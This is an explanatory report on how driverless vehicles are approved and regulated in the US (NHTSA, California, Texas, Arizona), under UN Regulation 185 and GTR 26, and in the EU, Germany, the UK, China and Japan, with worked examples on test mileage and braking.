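NHTSA can act against dangerous driving software even if it breaches no standard, because the agency's authority also covers safety defects. Waymo's recalls over how its cars handled floods, construction zones and school buses were all for such defects, and each followed mistakes the cars had made on public roads.

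A state may not set its own standard for equipment that a federal standard already covers. No federal standard covers an ADS, so states have been largely free to write rules on driverless operation.

| Question | Who answers it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do the brakes, lights and airbags meet federal standards? | The maker certifies; NHTSA may check | Before sale; checks come later |
| Does the vehicle have a safety defect, including in its software? | The maker or NHTSA, through a recall | After release |
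| May it drive itself on this state's roads? | The state | Before operation, if the state requires a permit |
| May it carry paying passengers? | The state's regulator of passenger transport | Before paid service |

### One robotaxi company's route through California

Suppose the maker of the imaginary city robotaxi wants to launch in California with ten test cars, each driving 100 miles a day.

The process starts with closed-course tests for each operational design domain (ODD). Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company itself decides from the results whether its cars are safe enough for public roads.

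The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries and damaged property, using insurance, a bond or its own funds. This minimum covers the whole company, however many cars it runs, and does not limit what a court can award. Damages from a single serious crash could exceed $5 million. News outlets reported that Cruise settled with the pedestrian its car dragged in 2023 for between $8 million and $12 million.

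The company can then apply for a permit to test with safety drivers. The $3,600 fee covers 10 cars and 20 drivers. Officials have 10 business days to check that the application is complete, but the rules set no deadline for the review that follows.

Ten cars driving 1,000 miles a day between them complete the required 50,000 miles in 50 days. The company can then apply to test without drivers, and has to keep its first permit while it does so. After another 50,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, it can apply to deploy. The three application fees add up to

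$3,600 + $3,600 + $3,275 = $10,475

This and 100 days of driving are trivial for a company that builds robotaxis. Gathering the evidence and waiting for officials will probably take much longer. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV has 30 business days to check whether a deployment application is complete, and another 30 to request corrections. It can't approve driverless deployment until 30 days after notifying the public.

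The department grants the deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the ADS poses no "unreasonable risk". The permit has no expiry date, unlike testing permits, which last two years.

### Lorries, slow shuttles and later changes

The mileage requirement depends on the type of vehicle.

| Stage | Most cars | Low-speed vehicles (top speed of 20 to 25 mph) | Heavy lorries (over 10,000 lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
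| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |
| Before a major change to the permit | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000, at least 50,000 of them in California |

A lorry company needs a million test miles before it can deploy without drivers in California. It can drive 800,000 of them in other states if it gives California the same reports on those miles as on miles driven there. Ten lorries each driving 500 miles a day would cover a million miles in 200 days.

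Even then, driverless lorries must keep to routes that are legal for their size. They may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. The state does not allow automated vehicles to carry oversize loads, bulk liquids in tankers or household goods.

A company needs approval before it makes a major change, which includes adding a new area, road type, vehicle model or SAE level, or new operating hours. During driverless testing, it must drive the required miles with safety drivers. A company that has already deployed may drive them with or without a safety driver, and can use simulations as well as road tests to support its updated safety case.

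The 25,000-mile requirement is the same whether the change adds a few suburban streets or every freeway in the state. A requirement that increased with the risk of the change would make more sense, but would be harder to write.

### What the company has to file

| Filing | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ODD | The conditions the cars are built for, and the restricted conditions they cannot handle reliably |
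| Response outside the ODD | How the ADS detects bad weather, and how it stops or hands over control |
| Certificate of limits | A statement that the design prevents automated driving outside the ODD |
| Safety case | A description of the argument and of the evidence for it |
| First-responder plan | How police, firefighters and ambulance crews can deal with the car safely |
| Notice to local authorities | The ODD, every public road the cars will use, the start date, and the days and hours |
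| Test record | Miles driven, collisions, hard braking, and system failures or immobilised vehicles |

When a company applies to deploy its cars, it must certify that they are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" the ODD. The sensible reading is that the ADS must refuse to start a trip outside its ODD and must end a trip safely if conditions change on the way. A robotaxi in sudden fog could not comply literally, because if the ADS switched itself off the moment visibility fell below the limit, nobody would be driving. The same regulation accepts a car that keeps going until it reaches a safe place to stop.

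The safety case has 14 core elements, including system design, testing, maintenance, cybersecurity and the company's safety management. While a safety driver is aboard, the company can leave out four of them: the ODD, remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse by passengers. It has to add these before driverless testing.

The DMV requires a "comprehensive description" of the safety case rather than the full case with all its evidence. It may request more information and consult outside experts. The company can mark trade secrets for removal from the public version, so an outsider may see the structure of the argument without the supporting numbers.

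The first-responder plan must explain how to approach the car, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power, get passengers out and tow it away. It must also show firefighters where they can cut into the body. The company must review the plan at least once a year and offer regular training to local crews.

Cities get notice of the cars, but the rule gives them no power to refuse them. The notice for driverless testing must include the number of vehicles, while the notice for deployment need not. A city could therefore know that a company is testing 20 cars on its streets, but not whether 50 or 500 will run in paid service. That seems backwards, since a large commercial fleet is more likely to block traffic.

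### Reports while the cars are running

During testing, companies file monthly reports on their miles, system failures and hard braking. Companies testing without drivers aboard also report immobilised vehicles. Companies must include every failure that led a safety driver to take over, even if a later simulation suggests the car would not have crashed. This requirement closes one of the gaps in the old disengagement reports.

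An immobilisation report covers how long the car was stuck, who moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks. It also records whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another, as might happen in a power cut.

A braking event is reportable if the ADS slows the car by at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must report the distance to the object that triggered the braking and the speed at which the gap was closing. An official can use these figures to estimate how hard the car needed to brake.

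Suppose a robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s² for an object 40 metres ahead, and the gap is closing at 15 m/s. If the object doesn't speed up or slow down, the necessary braking is

15² ÷ (2 × 40) ≈ 2.8 m/s²

The car braked about twice as hard as it had to, which could cause a rear-end collision. If the object was only 20 metres away, the required deceleration rises to 5.6 m/s² and the hard braking was justified. Even then, the company may have a problem, because the car should perhaps have detected the object sooner.

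These reports have two large gaps. They omit roads with limits below 35 mph, where many children and cyclists are. They also end when cars leave the testing programme, because the deployment rules do not require regular braking reports. Deployed fleets instead report their miles and immobilised vehicles every quarter.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue its maker a "notice of noncompliance". The maker must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was putting people at risk of injury. The notice carries no fine, but many notices would give officials a reason to investigate.

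The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, ODD or hours, or require a person in the car, instead of suspending the whole permit as it did with Cruise. These narrower limits are useful because the company's other services can continue, as Waymo's could when the DMV banned its driverless cars from freeways.

The department may also immediately suspend the permit for vehicles under an open federal recall of their ADS. The company must send the department a copy of any defect report on the day it files the report with NHTSA. This keeps the state informed, but gives the company a reason to hesitate before declaring a defect, since doing so could take its fleet off the road. Officials can reduce that risk by suspending permits only when it would be dangerous to run the vehicles before repairing them.

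### California's second set of permits

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire. The commission created pilot permits in 2018 and deployment permits in 2020.

| Commission permit | Safety driver aboard? | Fares allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No |
| Driverless pilot | No | No |
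| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes |

Each permit from the California Public Utilities Commission requires a matching one from the state's DMV, which assesses the driving. The commission mainly reviews how the service handles passengers. For driverless deployment, the company must submit a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, what a rider can do if a stranger tries to get in.

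This split can make it unclear which agency should handle a city's complaints. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had warned about cars getting in the way of fire crews. When a car blocks a fire engine, the problem involves how the car drives, how large the fleet is and how the company runs its service. The DMV's new power to limit fleets makes it easier for one agency to deal with all three.

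### Texas and Arizona

Until 2026 a company could run a driverless commercial service in Texas without a specific state permit if the vehicles met some basic legal conditions. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles since late May 2026. Tesla opened its Austin service almost a year before this requirement took effect.

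To get authorisation in Texas, a company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. The vehicles must also be registered, insured and compliant with federal law, and the company must give first responders a plan for dealing with them. Texas doesn't require a minimum test mileage or a safety case. The state's main new power is to suspend or restrict an authorisation when a company's vehicles endanger the public.

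Arizona requires less. Under a 2021 law, a company that wants to run vehicles with nobody aboard must file a plan for police interactions and a written statement that the vehicles meet conditions much like those in Texas. It doesn't have to wait for officials to evaluate the ADS. A company that charges passengers also needs the same kind of permit as ride-hailing companies.

| | California | Texas | Arizona |
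|---|---|---|---|
| State approval before driverless commercial service | Yes, in stages | Yes, one authorisation | No approval of the ADS; the company files a statement |
| Minimum test miles | Yes | No | No |
| Safety case | Yes | No | No |
| Plan for police or first responders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The imaginary robotaxi company could therefore start in Phoenix with a few documents, but would need 100,000 test miles to start in Los Angeles. Nobody has shown that California's stricter process produces safer cars. Waymo operates in all three states with similar vehicles and software, so its crash record can't show whether the process makes a difference. The rules matter more for a company whose cars are not ready, but such a company would probably start in Arizona or Texas.

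### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Under the June 2025 version, they have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report less serious ones involving an ADS monthly. Much of the evidence on Waymo's safety depends on these reports.

In 2026 NHTSA sought White House approval to collect the crash reports for three more years, and proposed streamlining them to reduce paperwork and focus on "safety critical information". The change is reasonable if it removes duplicate reports of scraped bumpers, but minor crashes are also the earliest sign that a new fleet has a problem.

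California's regulations require companies to give the state the same crash reports they file under NHTSA's order, and the June 2025 requirements will continue to apply there if NHTSA withdraws the order. The state also collects mileage, which the federal order does not. Crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage, because ten crashes in a month could be few for a large fleet but many for a small one.

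### Zoox and cars without pedals

Shepardson reports that a self-driving car that keeps the required human controls needs no approval from NHTSA. The maker of a conventional car fitted with an ADS can therefore go straight to state regulators. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may fail to meet federal standards, in which case its maker needs an exemption.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, built a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no driver's position. It originally certified that the car met all the federal standards. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 reported several apparent violations. Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025, and in August NHTSA granted one that allowed it to demonstrate the cars. The conditions required Zoox to remove or cover any statement that the cars complied with all the standards, and barred it from selling them or charging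 for rides.

On 29 July 2026, Zoox received a broader exemption for commercial use. It covers parts of eight standards and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA's (2026) summary of the order.

| Federal standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| 103 and 104 | Defrosting, wiping and washing the windscreen |
| 108 | Lights and reflectors |
| 111 | Rear visibility |
| 135 | Brakes |
| 201 and 208 | Protecting occupants in a crash |
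| 205 | Window glass |

Most of these rules assume that a person is looking out of the windscreen. The ADS needs clean cameras and lidar, which the windscreen standards do not cover, while a passenger doesn't need wipers to be safe.

The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it got the exemption, so the cap will not limit its deployment for some time.

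To get the exemption, Zoox had to show that its car was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. This comparison covers the vehicle, not how well it drives itself. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the order as saying that NHTSA had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption, and that there are no federal performance requirements for an ADS that replaces a human driver.

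NHTSA attached conditions that do concern the driving. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its cars operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). Zoox may not sell the cars to the public. The agency will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the ADS matures. It can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

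Zoox has to keep its remote operators in the United States because its car has no steering wheel. Waymo's cars have one, so the company can employ about half of its remote assistants in the Philippines. This is rather odd, since the wheel makes no difference to a passenger in the back of a robotaxi with no driver. If NHTSA thinks these conditions reduce the risk of driverless service, applying them to every company would be more consistent, but that would require new rules.

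The exemption also doesn't override state law. AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption* reports that Zoox plans to begin charging in Nevada within two weeks of the decision. In California, the company must file proof of the exemption with the DMV and complete the usual permit stages before charging fares.

### Changing the federal rules

The brake standard requires the driver to operate the main brakes with a foot control, so a car without a pedal fails to comply however short its stopping distance. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed separate requirements for cars without manual controls. The stopping distances would not change (The Brake Report, 2026). The public had until 26 August to comment (NHTSA, 2026).

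The agency has proposed similar changes to its standards for windscreens, gear shifting and tyre labels, and plans more for mirrors, lights and other equipment. Once it finishes these changes, companies like Zoox may no longer need exemptions. They would then not have to meet the conditions attached to exemptions, unless NHTSA had by then written standards for the ADS itself.

NHTSA has started work on such standards. A partnership with a branch of SAE International will spend $5 million over three years gathering data for them, and Holland & Knight (2026) describes the aim as one national framework in place of differing state rules. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029. If the standards come after the changes to the equipment rules, companies could sell cars without pedals for several years, needing no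 exemption and having no driving standard to meet.

NHTSA has also begun updating its 2017 voluntary guidance for developers. At the end of July 2026, it opened a docket, a public file for proposals and comments. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters one at a time and combine them after the public has commented. The topics include remote assistance, emergency crews, safety management and what a car should do after a crash. Companies will not have to follow the guidance, but a state could copy parts of it into its own permit rules.

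Another July rule lets the agency extend an exemption to vehicles that already existed when it took effect. This helps Zoox, whose 105 cars would otherwise have been too old to qualify. Robomart, which makes a small driverless delivery vehicle, has applied for its own exemption.

In February 2026 a House subcommittee narrowly approved the SELF DRIVE Act, which would raise each maker's exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. It would also require developers to prepare a safety case and would restrict states' power to regulate how an ADS performs. The limit was still 2,500 when Zoox got its exemption in July.

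### The argument over minimum miles

Developers often object that a fixed number of test miles is arbitrary, because they learn more from an hour in a crowded city centre than from a day on an empty road. California's rule partly addresses this by requiring test miles throughout the ODD, but it doesn't specify how many should be at night, in rain or near schools.

A stronger complaint is that California lets lorry companies count test miles from other states but doesn't let car companies do the same. A robotaxi company with ten million driverless miles in Phoenix would have to start in California with a safety driver and no miles counted. Local testing is still worthwhile, since streets and driving habits differ, but it is hard to see why only lorries should get credit for miles driven elsewhere.

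The requirement also burdens small companies more than large ones. The ten-car company needs 50 days for each stage, while a start-up with two cars needs 250. The requirement would barely affect Waymo. The minimum was meant to protect the public, but it also protects large companies from small competitors. However, a start-up with two cars also has less evidence that its system is safe.

These objections support changing the requirement more than abolishing it. The miles cost little compared with developing an ADS, and they expose common faults before the safety driver leaves. California could make them more informative by requiring a minimum number of encounters with things that have caused trouble, such as roadworks, emergency vehicles and stopped school buses, and by accepting some encounters from other states.

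### The objection to self-certification

Safety advocates worry more about the federal side. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that regulators seemed to favour mass deployment when there was "no evidence yet that they're safe". Her claim is too strong for Waymo, which has published a good deal of evidence, but it fairly describes a new company with few driverless miles.

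Carmakers reply that self-certification has worked for decades. A maker that certifies a bad brake risks a recall, fines and lawsuits, and the government doesn't have to inspect every new model before it goes on sale. The Zoox case gives some support to both sides, because NHTSA found the apparent violations, but only after the company had certified the car and put it on the road.

The defence is much weaker for driving ability, because no federal standard covers it. A maker can truthfully certify that its robotaxi meets every federal standard even if the car can't recognise a cyclist. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Aurora, thinks NHTSA's statement in the Zoox order will make it easier for Tesla to certify its Cybercab, since the performance of the ADS is not central to meeting the standards. Tesla had not applied for an exemption for the Cybercab by early August 2026.

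California also relies heavily on the manufacturer's own statements. The manufacturer certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe, and it signs its filings under penalty of perjury. The difference is that the DMV can refuse the permit if the evidence doesn't convince it.

Chase's group has called for a federal "vision test" for driverless cars, like the eye test for human drivers. NHTSA could probably write one sooner than a complete driving standard. An inspector might place dummies of adults, children and cyclists at set distances, by day and at night, and check whether the car detects them in time to stop. Two laboratories should be able to agree on the result, and a car that failed would clearly not be ready. A pass would be weaker evidence of readiness, because a car can detect someone and still hit them, as Uber's test car did in Tempe when it struck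 Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds after detecting her.

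## Approval in Europe, Asia and under UN rules

In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own vehicles, and regulators mostly check them after sale. Europe and Japan use type approval, in which a government authority examines a new type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The maker sends documents and a sample vehicle to the authority, such as Germany's KBA, which tests the sample or has a specialist laboratory test it. If the type passes, the authority issues a certificate, and the maker must build every later vehicle to match.

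Approving a product from a sample works well for headlamps. The authority measures the beam once, and every later lamp should produce the same beam. An automated driving system (ADS) is harder to approve this way because its behaviour depends on traffic that no laboratory can fully reproduce, and the maker may change the software within weeks.

Under the UN rules of June 2026, officials examine the company as well as the car. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

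### One set of rules, two treaties

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted for the same rules twice, as UN Regulation No. 185 and as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that two votes were needed because the main car markets belong to different treaties.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
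|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, with 62 parties | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | The EU, the UK, Japan | The US, Canada and China, as well as the EU, the UK and Japan |
| Does one country's approval count in the others? | Yes | No |
| How it becomes law | Automatically, unless enough countries object | Each country has to write it into its own law |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's 62 parties that the regulation will count as adopted, and take effect, after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. Blocking it would therefore take 13 objections by the end of January 2027, which seems unlikely because the vote was unanimous. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from the date it takes effect.

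A GTR binds countries much more loosely. Under the 1998 Agreement, each member is expected to start its own process for adopting the text and must explain in writing if it decides not to, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that American vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, while the GTR has manufacturers justify their own systems. American companies can therefore go on certifying their own cars.

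The same meeting amended about 90 older UN regulations so authorities can apply them to vehicles without the usual driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. NHTSA is making similar changes one standard at a time, which is why Zoox needed an exemption.

Mutual recognition saves a maker from repeating an assessment in dozens of countries, but it makes each of those countries dependent on whichever authority did the work. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also cover those that only accept another country's certificate. The British delegate replied that they cover only the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That is logical, because the accepting authority doesn't assess anything, but a maker with a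 weak safety case would have a good reason to apply to the least experienced authority it could find.

### What a maker has to show

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that it divides automated features into ADSF-1, which rely on a person who must take over when asked, and ADSF-2, which do not. These roughly match SAE's Levels 3 and 4. A vehicle with either kind must be able to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

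The maker of the imaginary city robotaxi would begin its application for approval with the ODD. According to Sidley's summary, the January 2026 draft of the GTR requires makers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, light and other road users. The robotaxi's ten-row table covers most of this. The system may be active only within the limits the maker has stated, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*.

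The rules on driving are broad. Under the draft, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity". No maker could guarantee that its system would never cause a collision over a billion miles, so an authority will have to read the first rule together with the general requirement that the system pose no unreasonable risk. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology, so a camera-only car could qualify if its maker presented a good enough case. Experts changed some wording on fallback and data recording before the June vote.

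The maker must cover three kinds of situation. The EU's own regulation on driverless vehicles uses the same division and defines each.

| Situation | Definition in the EU regulation, shortened | Example for the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Foreseeable, non-critical encounters within the ODD | A bus pulls out from a stop ahead |
| Critical | Unexpected, very rare conditions, or limits of the system itself | Low sun blinds the cameras as a cyclist swerves |
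| Failure | A part of the ADS or the vehicle fails | One steering channel dies in a roundabout |

Auditors then examine the company's safety management system, which must cover the vehicle from development to the end of its service. Before the Tempe crash, such an audit would probably have found that Uber had no formal safety plan, but it would not have shown whether a car recognises a school bus.

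The authority reviews the safety case and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker has to show that its simulator is credible. If it submits 10,000 simulated stops on wet roads, for example, the authority could pick 20 and have the maker repeat them on a wet track. If the real car consistently needs three metres more to stop than the simulated one, the other 9,980 results are also suspect. The authority can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, but most of the evidence comes from the maker.

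After approval, the maker must still monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle must also carry a recorder for data about the automated driving.

Crashes are too rare to give much early warning, so the European Commission has studied other measures. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the Commission's test of these measures on American driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Even with these good scores, most individual alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. Such measures are more useful for detecting that a whole fleet has started following too closely after an update.

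### How good is a competent and careful driver?

Under the central standard in the UN rules, an ADS must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher bar than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk or looking at a phone. But the standard doesn't define a measurement, so two reasonable people could measure it differently.

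Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a child runs out 25 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs

13.9 × 0.75 + 13.9²/(2 × 7) = 10.4 + 13.8 ≈ 24 m

and just stops. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres and hits the child at roughly 42 km/h. Now suppose a robotaxi hits the child at 15 km/h. It did worse than the quick driver and far better than the slow one, and many people would call both drivers competent and careful.

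UN Regulation 157, the older rule for Level 3 motorway driving, offers two mathematical models of a competent and careful human driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested them on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. One model tended to brake later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the events, although the real drivers avoided a collision in all 38. The other braked much earlier than the real drivers. A maker that compared its car with the late-braking model would have an easier standard to meet than the regulation's wording suggests.

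Under guidance proposed in July 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the competent and careful driver is a general comparator, no single method is presumed better, and makers should explain how they apply the idea, including any national differences. This flexibility is understandable, because a model built for cut-ins on a motorway is little use for judging how a vehicle responds to a child on a side street. But it also lets each maker propose the driver it will be judged against. Authorities could limit this by publishing the comparators they have accepted, so that later applicants would have to explain why they were proposing a worse one.

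The full guidance document went to the World Forum in November and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guidance helps authorities interpret the rules and creates no new obligations.

### What the second phase has to settle

The experts left much unfinished. A new working group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver its draft amendments by January 2029.

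The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for checking them, and that some checks have no corresponding requirement. One authority could therefore reasonably skip a requirement that has no check, while another could invent its own test for it.

The list also includes how makers should describe an ODD. The draft names the topics a description must cover, but one maker may give exact limits and another vague ones, which makes it hard for a country that has to accept the certificates to compare them. Requiring the attributes of ISO 34503 would help, though the definitions would then need to be updated as new sensors appear.

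On remote support, the United Kingdom proposes four categories: remote termination, which disables a feature until someone lifts the order; fleet management, which only involves watching; remote assistance; and remote driving. It wants to agree on definitions first and consider new requirements later, including what an ADS must do when expected help doesn't arrive. Waymo's cars had that problem during the San Francisco power cut, so it seems worth addressing sooner.

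The handover to a human has attracted the most proposals, mainly from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. They want the car to stop any film as soon as the handover begins, though music could continue. The ADS would reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and could take control back if the car became unstable. To count as "suitably engaged", a person would have to be in a position to reach the controls, look at the relevant parts of the road and show an appropriate response.

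They also found that the current text could be misread as requiring a car to hand over control whenever a user asks. In a car that needs no fallback user, someone who has just woken up could press the button and take control before being fit to drive. Under the proposal, the car would first have to determine that the person was available.

End-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive, raise a different difficulty. Japan notes that they can respond flexibly and need less detailed maps, but that investigators may struggle to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. In the Cruise crash, investigators could establish that the software had labelled the collision a side impact, but a single large model might never produce such a label. So far, Japan has proposed only a process, in which the group would identify the issues,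 discuss them and then consider amendments.

The Netherlands suggests regulating how companies manage their AI, including training data, testing and change control, so that authorities needn't re-approve every updated model. This would speed up fixes, but authorities would have to trust the company's judgement that an update was harmless, and the school-bus recall is a reason to be careful about that.

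Another British proposal would let an authority approve an ADS separately from the vehicle. A supplier such as Nuro could then supply one approved system to several carmakers. Dividing responsibility between supplier and carmaker would be difficult, because the same software may stop well in one vehicle and badly in another with weaker brakes.

In a smaller dispute, the group Sentient Futures asked for the definition of "other road user" to include animals. Experts replied that the rules already list animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some wondered whether a car would have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the matter further.

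### The European Union's limit on numbers

The EU set rules for approving vehicles that need no driver before the UN did, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. As adopted, the regulation covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. A car may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary, which rules out motorway features like Drive Pilot. Those come under UN Regulation 157.

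The maker files a description of the ODD, the sensors, the fallback strategy and the conditions under which the car requests human help. It also files a signed statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. Each version of the software that matters for approval has its own identification number, so an inspector can check whether a car is running the version the authority approved.

"Unreasonable risk" has an unusually concrete definition here. It means a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A robotaxi is therefore compared with ordinary taxis, including those with tired drivers. A robotaxi slightly safer than the average taxi would not pose an unreasonable risk under this definition, but it could still fall short of the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver.

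Under the regulation, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre or change the route, but may not drive. After an emergency stop, the operator can ask the ADS to move the car to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. Waymo's tool for moving a car onto a shoulder at 2 mph (3.2 km/h) resembles this, but Tesla's remote driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) would not be allowed.

Driverless vehicles have entered the EU market through a scheme for small production runs, which exempts them from some other vehicle rules. A 2026 act on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, gives the scheme's limit as 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year across the EU. A company would therefore need more than two and a half years to register 4,000 vehicles of one type, about the size of Waymo's fleet in December 2026. The act identifies automated valet parking as ready for large-scale production. This is a sensible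 place to start because a car in a garage moves slowly and can usually just stop.

The limit of 1,500 vehicles per type restricts how much damage a bad design can do, but it is the same for a dangerous type as for a very safe one.

### Germany approves the streets separately

EU approval covers the vehicle and leaves each country free to regulate its operation on the road. Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, for example, the KBA issues an operating permit for the vehicle, and the responsible authority in each federal state approves the streets where it will run.

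A company that wants to run driverless shuttles in Hamburg therefore needs approval from two bodies. The KBA considers whether the shuttle can handle, for example, tram crossings in general. The state authority considers whether the proposed route suits this shuttle, and may know that one crossing floods or that schoolchildren cross at another. ISO recommends a similar comparison between the ODD and the target operational domain, but here an official makes it too. The disadvantage is that a company expanding to ten cities may need ten sets of local approvals for the same vehicle.

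German law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can switch off the automated driving or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. Vehicles not yet ready to operate this way need a KBA test permit, and someone on site must watch them constantly during tests.

### The United Kingdom's timetable

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its approval system is still to come. In June 2025 the government announced that pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services could begin in spring 2026, and that the full system would follow in the second half of 2027.

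Technical approval may draw heavily on the UN rules, but the Act adds further layers, which Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* lists as authorisation, licensing and regulation in use. The transport secretary must first authorise the vehicle as self-driving, and a company or other body takes legal responsibility for how it drives. If the vehicle does not need anyone aboard to take charge, its operator also needs a licence. Unlike cities in California, local taxi-licensing authorities can block a taxi-like pilot, because the company needs their consent. In London, that authority is Transport for London.

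The Act's safety standard is that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Alternatives had been discussed for years. The joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales compared that standard with two others: safer than the average driver, and as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some of those consulted thought all three were too low. The no-fault standard would excuse a car that drove legally into a collision a careful person would have foreseen, though it sounds like the strictest of the three.

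British companies can already test automated vehicles without a special permit if a safety driver or remote operator is ready to take over. The law therefore imposes few requirements when the software is least mature, and relies on a government code of practice and ordinary traffic law.

### China and Japan

In China, companies go through local testing before national approval. Under trial rules from 2021, cities and provinces decide who may test on their roads. The company must describe the conditions its system is designed for, and the safety driver needs at least three years' driving experience. Before carrying people or goods in a "demonstration", a company must complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of testing in the area without causing a crash or breaking traffic law. At 30 km/h, 1,000 km takes about 33 hours. The requirement is far lower than California's 50,000 miles, though cities can ask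 for more.

In 2023 four Chinese ministries opened a further stage, in which makers of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles can seek national approval for limited use. The first two Level 3 cars were approved in December 2025. Changan's was allowed to drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion on named roads in Chongqing, and Arcfox's at up to 80 km/h on named roads in Beijing. Defining an ODD partly by named roads makes it narrow but leaves little doubt about where the system may be used.

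China's transport ministry set a staffing ratio in 2023. A highly automated taxi needs a safety driver aboard. A fully automated one can instead use remote operators in areas the city has approved, with at least one operator for every three cars. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 operators on duty. Waymo, with a fleet of about that size, reported about 70 in February 2026. A fleet staffed at the Chinese ratio would have coped better with the San Francisco power cut, but the ratio stays the same however often the cars need help, so a company can't reduce its staffing by improving its software.

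China's delegate told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's own regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds further provisions.

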